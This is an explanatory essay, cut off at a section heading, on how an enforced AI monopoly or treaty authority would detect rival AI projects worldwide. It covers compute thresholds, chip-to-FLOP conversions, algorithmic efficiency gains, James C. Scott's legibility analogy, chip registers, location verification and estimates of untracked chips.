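# Detecting rival AI projects worldwide: what an enforced AI monopoly would have to see

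## Why an enforced AI monopoly must be able to see everywhere

In an enforced AI monopoly, only one project, state or coalition may develop the most advanced artificial intelligence, and it stops everyone else by law or armed force. To do that, it has to detect rival projects, meaning any AI development above the permitted level that it has not approved, anywhere in the world. Most technical writing on how to find such projects comes from people who want a treaty or a pause, and their methods only partly apply to a monopoly.

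The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) described a more general concept, the "singleton", in *What is a Singleton?*. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world republic would qualify, and so would a dictatorship, an unassailable superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. An AI monopoly is narrower, since other states could keep their armies and tax offices and lose only the right to build advanced AI, but it could still lead to a singleton. Bostrom describes an agency with a decisive lead in AI using its superiority to stop others from catching up, and adds that good enough surveillance might make a singleton permanent.

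The plainest blueprint for an AI monopoly is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes an international body that would be "the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI". Member states would outlaw large training projects everywhere else, make cloud companies block them, and withhold AI chips from countries that did not join. The paper does not address whether this is politically feasible.

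As of December 2026, no monopoly or treaty governs AI worldwide. The United States and China have mostly agreed to talk. In September they settled on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree*, 2026), but that week's summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In November, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how that would work. Checking each other's AI development is still a subject for research papers, such as *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

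Two proposals go into the most detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This nonprofit expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training projects, track AI chips and restrict some research, for decades if necessary. The other proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under it, the United States and China would make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of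 companies catch up with the leaders.

Neither MIRI's draft nor Plan A would give one project a monopoly. MIRI's draft also binds its own sponsors, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of Plan A, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that an AI monopoly or oligopoly would be "terrible". But a halt could turn into a monopoly when it is lifted. MIRI's draft lists a globally monitored joint project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines that option, assumes that everyone outside the project would stay under the old restrictions, and warns that the project could become powerful relative to any single signatory state.

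### What there is to watch

Building an advanced AI model takes computing power, research and data. The model is a long list of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. A process called a training run sets their values. A program repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its output falls from the target, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

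All of this is arithmetic, and specialized chips do it in parallel. "Compute" is the usual word for their processing power, and its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A legal limit, or compute threshold, can take either of two forms, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*. Total FLOP measures a training run, much as distance measures a journey. FLOP per second measures a chip, or a building full of chips, as speed measures a car. The two are connected:

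total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second of each chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of work

Analysts measure mixed hardware in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. A thousand H100s running at half speed perform 5 × 10^17 operations per second and reach 10^24 operations in two million seconds, or about 23 days. Both the MAGIC proposal and MIRI's draft would forbid training above that total. An authority that cannot observe the calculation itself can still look for the thousand chips.

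Research and data are much harder to look for than chips. Research yields better algorithms, which reach the same ability with fewer operations, and data is the text, code and other material a model learns from. Both are information and can cross borders without leaving a trace. Chips are physical objects, and frontier development needs thousands of them, at a high price. Hausenloy and colleagues chose compute as their lever for this reason, and the first technical argument for it in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is that advanced AI cannot do without compute. Compute is still only a proxy for capability. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that as algorithms improve, smaller runs will produce equally capable models, so the authority would have to keep lowering its threshold.

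Finished weights pose a separate problem, because anyone who copies the file has the model without having to train it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments must monitor even small groups of chips able to run it, which may be prohibitively difficult. It would be far easier to prevent the model from being trained.

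### From exclusivity to worldwide detection

A monopolist claims to be the only developer anywhere in the world, so a single counterexample makes the claim false. A company can call itself the market leader after studying its main competitors, but a claim to be the only developer covers every place where development could happen.

Control over part of the world is not enough. Developers can generally get around a local ban by moving, as Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), and those already elsewhere can carry on. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt on anyone else, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

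The case for worldwide detection assumes that a single rival's success would be enough to do the damage. Most laws still work when many violations go undetected. A tax office that misses one return in twenty, for example, still funds the government. But for Scher and colleagues, anyone who built superintelligence "anywhere on earth" would threaten everyone else. A monopolist who cared only about staying on top would also see one success as too many, because a rival with an equal system would end the monopolist's supremacy, and one leaked copy of the weights can create many rivals.

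The authority must therefore be able to establish that no rival project exists. A single photograph of an illegal data center proves that there is a rival, but ruling out rivals requires searching everywhere one could be, with methods that would have found it. Koopmanschap and Barten say the search for hidden computing capacity succeeds when no facility above the threshold is unknown. A nearly complete search is less reassuring than its percentage suggests, because people who hide a project will put it where nobody has searched.

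The argument's weak point is its assumption that a small rival is dangerous. The monopoly only has to see the places where a dangerous project would fit. If such a project needs as much power as a town, few buildings could house it and satellites can find most of them, but if it needs only one rack of chips, it could be in almost any building. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, expects deals between distrustful states to become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise conclude that as the necessary compute shrinks, searches for hidden sites will fail before tracking new chips or inspecting known sites does.

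### How much sight each aim requires

An authority that only wants to keep a lead can leave small rivals alone. Plan A is an example, although in it several companies in several countries hold the lead. According to Alexander, who wrote some of its text, the planners think the United States and China could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, or about 66 for every hidden one. They calculate that a government training a secret military AI on the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. These are estimates, and nobody has attempted the search. A lead also protects only against dangers that depend on relative strength. Kokotajlo makes an exception for biological weapons, because attack may beat defense there and an actor far behind could still do great harm.

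Under a total ban, the same 1.5 percent is more dangerous, because a hidden project has no legal rivals to keep ahead of and needs only time. This is why Scher and colleagues insist that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just from their share. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and 1.5 percent of that is about 300,000. If each matched an H100 and all worked together at half speed, they would pass 10^24 operations in under two hours. MIRI's draft therefore forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, which would have cost around $500,000 in 2025.

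Where a monopoly falls between these depends on how fast the monopolist moves. The MAGIC institution would start by building safer versions of existing models, and would pause whenever it could not prove a system safe. Each pause would give hidden rivals time to catch up. During a long pause, the institution would need to see almost as much as it would to enforce a total ban, so a more cautious monopolist would need more surveillance.

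A treaty whose members open themselves to inspection can help preserve a lead or enforce a ban. Its members supply information about themselves, because each government offers proof of its own compliance to get proof that the others are complying. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, owners declare most existing chips when the agreement starts, which brings those chips under control, and the search covers only what remains hidden. Declarations are not enough on their own. Scher and colleagues expect Beijing and Washington each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so both would keep looking.

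### What a monopolist gives up

The largest loss in moving from a treaty to an enforced monopoly is reliable declarations from governments. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that governments could declare. Under a treaty, a government that declares its data centers gets its rival's list in return and keeps its own industry, within limits. Under a monopoly, a government outside the privileged project would have strong reason to leave data centers off its list, because it would be telling the authority what to shut down or take over.

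A monopolist would also lose access to its rivals' data centers. In Plan A, American auditors work inside Chinese data centers and Chinese auditors inside American ones, and each side accepts the intrusion because it is mutual. A monopolist would inspect its rivals without being inspected, so they would not have that reason to accept it. The chip trade presents the same problem. Alexander describes control over new chips as easy because Washington and Beijing would each instruct the firms within their reach, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC on one side, and Huawei and the manufacturer SMIC on the other. An American monopoly could not count on Huawei's sales records, nor a Chinese one on Nvidia's.

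A monopolist would keep using satellites, spies and export controls, since they need nobody's consent. Violations would also be easier to identify, because any unapproved frontier project would be one, whereas inspectors under Plan A must judge whether a company's frontier research stays within agreed limits. How much reporting the monopolist would lose depends on which countries take part. MAGIC would be open to every country and would share the benefits among members, which gives governments a reason to join and declare. The more countries join, the more its monitoring would resemble a treaty's. A monopoly held by one state against the rest would have to find for itself almost everything that a treaty's members would report.

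### Legibility: the German forests

Whoever searches for rival AI projects needs records, and someone has to decide what goes into them. The political scientist James C. Scott gave the standard account of how states make that decision. His early research examined how people in Southeast Asia resisted authority, as Rinehart (2024) recalls in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*. That research led to the concept of legibility, the degree to which a central authority can understand a society or a landscape from the records it keeps. Scott (1998) introduces the concept in *Seeing Like a State* with the example of scientific forestry, which officials developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800.

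The crown wanted to know one thing about its forests, how much revenue their timber could yield each year. Foresters had been dividing the woods into as many equal plots as there were years in the growth cycle and felling one plot a year. Poor maps and unevenly scattered large trees made the income unpredictable, and by the late eighteenth century wood was running short. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants count the trees in a carefully chosen sample plot. They walked through it abreast, carrying boxes of nails in five colors, one for each size of tree, and marked every tree with the right nail. Each man had started with a known number of nails, so the nails left over showed how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians then calculated the volume of saleable wood in a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, for each size class. Foresters could use the resulting tables to estimate the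 stock, growth and yield of an entire forest.

The tables covered only commercial wood. They omitted the leaves that peasants used as fodder and thatch, the fruit, the bark and roots used in medicines, and the twigs used for bedding and fences. They also left out nearly all other plants and animals, and most of what people did in the forest, such as grazing animals, making charcoal, worshipping or taking refuge. Scott does not blame the officials for abstracting, which almost any analysis requires, and their narrow focus gave them a view of the whole forest.

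More importantly, the foresters then remade the forest to suit the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Norway spruce became the favorite. An unskilled crew could now work by a few written rules, and in the extreme case the chief forester could tell what was in the forest from maps and tables without visiting it.

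The new forests were profitable for a long time. They reversed the decline in the wood supply, and forestry schools around the world taught the German method. Peasants immediately lost their grazing, food and medicines, but the damage to the timber took about a century to show, because a crop of trees might need eighty years to mature. The first planting of spruce drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. With the undergrowth and dead wood gone, the soil grew thinner, insects that specialized in spruce multiplied, and storms felled whole stands of equal age. Richard Plochmann, whom Scott quotes, put the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Germans coined the word *Waldsterben*, forest death, for the worst cases. Foresters responded by putting up nesting boxes and having schoolchildren tend ant colonies, but they kept planting a single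 species.

For an authority watching AI, the obvious *Normalbaum* is the H100-equivalent. It reduces many kinds of hardware, held by hospitals, universities and armies, to one quantity that officials can add up, but it omits what people are doing with the machines. More data would not necessarily fix this. Rinehart cites a 2019 Pew survey in which 27 percent of Facebook users felt that the company's advertising categories misrepresented them, despite everything Facebook had collected about them.

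Scott also notes that the forest comparison is limited because the crown's taxpayers, unlike trees, were political actors. They responded to the officials' measurements by fleeing, quietly evading them and sometimes revolting. AI developers can also move and hide, and they will know what the authority is counting.

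## Defining an unauthorized project so that it can be counted

Before an authority can look for rival projects, it has to decide what counts as one. It is mainly concerned with what a model could do, such as help design a weapon or take over the work of AI researchers. But officials studying chip sales or satellite photographs can't test the model, so they need a proxy for danger that they can measure from outside, preferably before training ends.

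Most proposals define an unauthorized project by the compute it uses. Developers must buy or rent the chips in advance, so a rule can require permission before a training run begins. Compute also tracks ability fairly well at any one time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of ability by combining their scores on 38 tests. Each tenfold increase in training compute added roughly the same amount of ability.

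### Total FLOP, speed and cluster size

A rule about compute can limit the total FLOP of a training run, the speed of the hardware in FLOP per second, or the number of chips in one place. Total FLOP is the best guide to what the finished model will do, but to check it, inspectors must know how long and how efficiently the chips ran, and whether they were all working on the same model. Speed is easier to check because inspectors can calculate it from a list of the equipment, whatever the equipment is used for. A limit on cluster size, such as 16 H100s, is a speed limit that inspectors can check by counting chips, provided that officials set a conversion rate for every other type of chip.

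A limit on total operations (FLOP) covers different work than a limit on computing speed or cluster size. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains that some research uses few operations but needs a lot of hardware at once. For example, engineers looking for a better way to split training across many chips need the chips but may not have to train a whole model. They could stay below any limit on total FLOP, and only a limit on speed or cluster size would cover them.

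Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which give numbers. The four are MIRI's draft treaty, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025).

| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Licenses or monitors runs above | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
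| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP (monitored) | monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensed) | license above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensed) | license above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

Post-training is the training that developers give a model after the first, largest stage. Without a separate limit on it, someone could take a large existing model and improve it in a run too small to break the main rule. Miotti and colleagues would close the same loophole by requiring a license for any modification that makes a model more capable, however few operations it takes.

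The limits in these bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Andrea Miotti helped write plans at both ends of the range, including the MAGIC proposal, which has the same limit as MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues chose their low figure because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. Their ban would have ruled out training models already in public use in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

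### Converting chips into FLOP

To enforce a limit on total FLOP, an authority has to translate it into numbers of chips. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption for an H100 is 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 40 percent of its peak. Ten thousand chips then perform 4 × 10^18 per second. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, and in that time the cluster completes about 10^25 operations. The same calculation gives these figures for other sizes:

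| H100s | FLOP in 30 days | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^23 | about 5 years |
| 100 | 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7 hours |

These numbers can be used to check whether the limits in each proposal are consistent with one another. A cluster of 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities, would take about five years to reach the compute level at which training is banned. But it would pass 10^22 FLOP, the point at which a run needs approval, in only 18 days. The cluster limit therefore helps enforce the ban but does little to enforce the approval requirement.

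If the speed limits refer to peak speed, the 10^19 FLOP per second in *A Narrow Path* corresponds to about 10,000 H100s. A cluster that size would take nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit would stop most developers long before the limit on total compute did. Aguirre's speed limit allows about 100,000 H100s, which could reach the same total in nine and a half months.

The conversion also depends on how precisely the chips store numbers. Vladimir Nesov, in a LessWrong comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), says that older Nvidia chips run about twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in the 16-bit format common in training, and that the new Rubin chip runs about 4.4 times as fast. A developer who can train in 8 bits would finish in half the time or less, so a rule that does not specify the format leaves its limit unclear.

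Finally, the table treats each cluster as separate. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips hold just over 1,000 H100s, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month if their owners managed to train one model across all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten list progress in such low-bandwidth training as one of the trends that make any given threshold harder to maintain.

### How better algorithms move the line

Ho and colleagues estimated how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, using a simple equation:

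C = k log F + b

C is a model's ability and F is its training compute. The number k expresses how much ability rises with extra compute, and b expresses the quality of the algorithms and data. The value of k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, which were used because the models within each family shared one training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of ability shrank each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

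At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP to reach now will take 10^25 / 6^3, or about 5 × 10^22, in three years. A job that keeps 10,000 H100s busy for a month today would then need 16 of them for less than three months. To keep covering the same ability, an authority would have to cut its compute limit tenfold about every 15 months. Developers who obeyed an unchanged limit would still make progress. With compute held constant, Ho and colleagues expect a yearly gain of roughly half the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

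The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates from the Llama families ranged from no gain to fiftyfold a year, and a second measure, which follows the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, gave ninefold. Over three years, no gain would leave the 10^25 FLOP unchanged, while a fiftyfold yearly gain would reduce it to about 8 × 10^19. The method also assumes equally fast progress at every scale, but many past improvements helped large runs more than small ones, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out. If that continues, applying the sixfold gain to a hidden project with 16 chips overstates what it could do.

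Rivals who are catching up may gain faster than the leaders. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests the much higher figure in its title. One commenter objects that the result comes mainly from including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers, many people believe, used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter accepts, however, that later developers matched such models with far less compute, and these followers are the ones a monopolist has to worry about.

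### How much compute the leading models used

Outsiders can misjudge even where the frontier is now. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, had associated leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

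Overestimating the compute behind a good model is the worse error for a detector, because it leads analysts to underestimate what a rival can do with the chips it has. Kaplan's figures also make the higher limits look weak. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both ban runs above 10^27 FLOP, but by his figures most of the year's Claude models would have needed at most a license.

The LessWrong user backslashN called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A's openness about research, for instance, assumes that inspectors are watching every cluster large enough to exploit the results. Nesov replied that everything depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, and thought Anthropic's larger Fable and Mythos models probably took more than 10^26 operations. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26, and the methods that became available in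 2026 are about three times as efficient, a copycat would still need around 10^26. That is nine and a half months of work for 10,000 H100s, which is a large project to conceal. At the sixfold rate, it would take about two and a half years before 100 chips could do the same work in the same time.

### Experiments and other compute

Counting only the compute used in a final training run leaves out the experiments that came before it. Developers test designs on small models, abandon some runs and repeat others, and each of these runs can stay well below a compute threshold. A rule about individual runs would let a rival do nearly all its preparation legally.

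One remedy is to count everything a company's chips do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log the chip hours, chip type and purpose of every workload, and publish the totals. In their hypothetical example, making models more capable takes 66 percent of the compute at a company that is not holding back and 20 percent at one that is. They warn that companies could cheat the basic version of the scheme, but think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also lists compute allocation as something a company should report.

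Such logs suit companies that the authority already knows. A hidden project will not submit one, so limiting the hardware is better for detection. The chips that run the experiments can usually do the final run as well, and an inspector who finds them does not have to decide which was under way. But a hardware limit also catches people who own the same chips for harmless uses.

### Why not define violations by ability?

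A rule that named the dangerous abilities themselves would not become obsolete as algorithms grew more efficient. Some AI developers already specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons, and then test their models for those abilities. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one possible test. Novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

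A test like this requires access to the model. An authority can run it on products that anyone can buy, or inside a laboratory that lets inspectors in, but not on a project that nobody has found. The test would also come late, because the weights would already exist and might have leaked.

Loss, a measure between compute and ability, is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model, however much compute was used to train it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own curve, but described drawbacks to basing limits on loss. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write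 code and solve science problems. Also, only someone with access to the model can supply the figure.

An authority can still use ability to choose its compute limit. A monopolist has advanced models of its own and can test how little compute it needs to produce a dangerous one. The result would apply only to methods the monopolist knows, and a rival may have found ones that need less compute.

### Lowering the threshold, and what it costs

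Defenders of compute limits reply that an authority can lower them as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues planned for this in MIRI's draft, which would let governments change the thresholds after it took effect and would require the consent of only a small number of them, so that changes could be quick.

Each reduction gives the authority more places to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten use 2023 estimates by Pilz and Heim, which put between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100s. These counts include data centers of every kind and probably miss some, particularly in China. At the estimated sixfold yearly rate of progress, the authority would have to move from the shorter list to the longer one in a little over two and a half years, and the smaller sites are also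 much harder to find.

A lower threshold covers more people who have no connection with frontier AI. Sacks made this objection to a bill drafted by Anthropic that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, predicting that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). As computing gets cheaper, more firms can afford to cross the same threshold each year. A fixed limit can therefore miss dangerous projects while covering ordinary businesses.

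A monopolist could lower the limit more easily than treaty members, because it would exempt its own project, while a government that votes for a reduction under a treaty also restricts its own laboratories. Each reduction would take more legal uses away from the firms and countries outside the monopolist's project and give them more reason to hide chips. A monopolist that wanted only to stay ahead could instead tie the limit to its own best model and raise it as that model improved. This would spare most small users but leave the danger of biological weapons.

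The authority could also try to slow algorithmic progress so that the threshold did not have to fall so fast. MIRI's draft restricts research partly for this purpose. A cap on compute might achieve some of this by itself, because improvements that help only in very large runs are of little use to anyone limited to small ones.

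## Counting the world's AI chips

A limit on hardware is useful only if the authority knows where the hardware is. The most direct way to find out is to keep a chip register that lists every AI chip with its owner and location. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers. Chips all come from a small number of factories, whereas secret data centers may be hard to detect, and as developers learn to train one model across several sites, no single one has to be very large.

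No government keeps a worldwide register of AI chips, but parts of one exist. Outside estimates and smuggling cases give some idea of how many chips such a register would miss.

### From the factory to the data center

Koopmanschap and Barten list the few companies that can carry out each main step in making an AI chip. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC uses these machines to make almost all advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the logic chips with data. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into a single unit.

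A census would start with these firms' records. ASML's sales show which factories could make advanced chips. Inspectors could then check one supplier against another, because every finished chip needs logic, memory and packaging. If the memory makers have shipped enough for a million chips and the packaging plant reports 900,000, someone has to account for the rest as stock, scrap or theft. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) already estimates from outside how much of each component the leading chip designers use. MIRI's team would also put cameras in the factories, count parts at several stages of production, and check that defective parts are thrown away.

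Each finished chip then needs a number in the register, linked to an owner and a declared site. The authority also needs a chain of custody, in which the sender and the receiver both report every transfer. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each chip through testing, packaging and installation, and refusing transfers out of the monitored system by default.

An American monopolist could do much of this without China's consent, since the main suppliers are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. It would still need the other three governments to cooperate. A Chinese monopolist would have no comparable control over the suppliers.

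### Checking that the chips are still there

Inspectors can check a random sample of a site's chips instead of counting every chip on every visit. Suppose a site has declared 10,000 chips and secretly sold 100 of them. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random from the register and ask to see them, the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so they would detect the sale about 95 percent of the time. Sampling from the register cannot reveal chips that were never listed in it. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections like this could begin immediately, with security cameras to watch the chips between visits.

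The alternative is to have the chip report its own location. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored on it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China. The owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s.

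This method needs no access to the building and can reveal only a chip's general location, which makes it easier for owners to accept. Its main weakness, as Scher and Thiergart explain, is that anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can have another device answer from the approved place. They think chips will probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on the method. Chips that are switched off or disconnected will not answer, so the authority would have to send someone to investigate each time a chip fails to respond.

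### American law and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the United States Congress, is the closest thing to a legal requirement for such checks. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over chips allegedly diverted to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The bill was not yet law in early December, but on December 3 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

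The bill leaves open how good the checks would be. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists three acceptable methods: facility inspections, location signals, and the companies' own statements. In the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose a requirement, and periodic audits would satisfy it. Rehman objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that owners who can predict an audit can move the evidence beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors come at short notice.

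The bill would also cover only chips that leave the United States. That makes sense as a measure against smuggling, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is inside the country. A worldwide register based on the bill would initially omit most of the world's chips.

Chipmakers have given conflicting accounts, in public and in private, of whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. According to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could of course do the tracking.

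In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers and could show which country the chips are in. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. This would create a register of some foreign chips, but a private company would run it, and it would cover only customers who buy openly.

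### How complete is the count?

The best public substitute for a register comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips, or 78 percent, to an owning company. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. The number of physical chips is smaller, since newer models count for more than one H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as 2.3.

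Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own about 71 percent of the total. Epoch did not trace 4.5 million units to a particular company. Of these, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch treats as a single group. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

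Even the traced share is estimated rather than counted from lists of chips. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from chipmakers' revenue, then divides them among buyers using company statements and financial analysts' work, according to its *Methodology*. Where the sources conflicted, Epoch adjusted some companies' shares by a percentage point or two. Nvidia sold an estimated 2.7 million Hopper chips in 2024, so one percentage point is 27,000 chips, enough for two large hidden clusters. An authority that could demand Nvidia's sales records would avoid most of this error.

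Knowing who owns the chips is also not enough to locate them. Epoch has matched about 15 percent of the 20.2 million to particular facilities, but it looked only for large ones.

The count describes the end of 2025 and is well out of date, but Epoch AI has not published a newer total by owner. New computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch, and in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equal to 2 million H100s, a tenth of the stock in the count. Epoch has since used customs records to estimate where chips end up, which put China's share at about 10 percent, compared with just above 5 percent in the ownership count. The two figures measure different things over different periods, but a monopolist worried about China would want to know why they differ so much.

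### How many chips would stay hidden?

A government search would find more than Epoch has. A member of MIRI's team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would still escape the team's proposed regime, but says nobody really knows. The Plan A figure that Alexander reported, 98.5 percent of chips traced, would leave about 303,000 missing from the stock at the end of 2025. That is within the MIRI range and enough for thirty clusters of 10,000. The table compares the estimates.

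| Estimate | H100-equivalents missing | Share of 20.2 million | Clusters of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI team, low end | 10,000 | 0.05% | 1 |
| Plan A | 303,000 | 1.5% | 30 |
| MIRI team, high end | 500,000 | 2.5% | 50 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, public sources | about 1 million | 5% | 100 |

Any one of these clusters could perform 10^26 operations in nine and a half months. According to Kaplan's December 2026 disclosure, Anthropic used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released that year. Even at the low end of MIRI's range, the missing chips would therefore be enough for one serious project, if a single group held them all and knew how to use them. They might instead be scattered among hundreds of unconnected owners, and none of these estimates shows how concentrated they would be.

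A fixed percentage also means more chips as the stock grows. If the authority began its count when the world had 60 million H100-equivalents, 1.5 percent of that stock would be 900,000.

### What smuggling shows about partial controls

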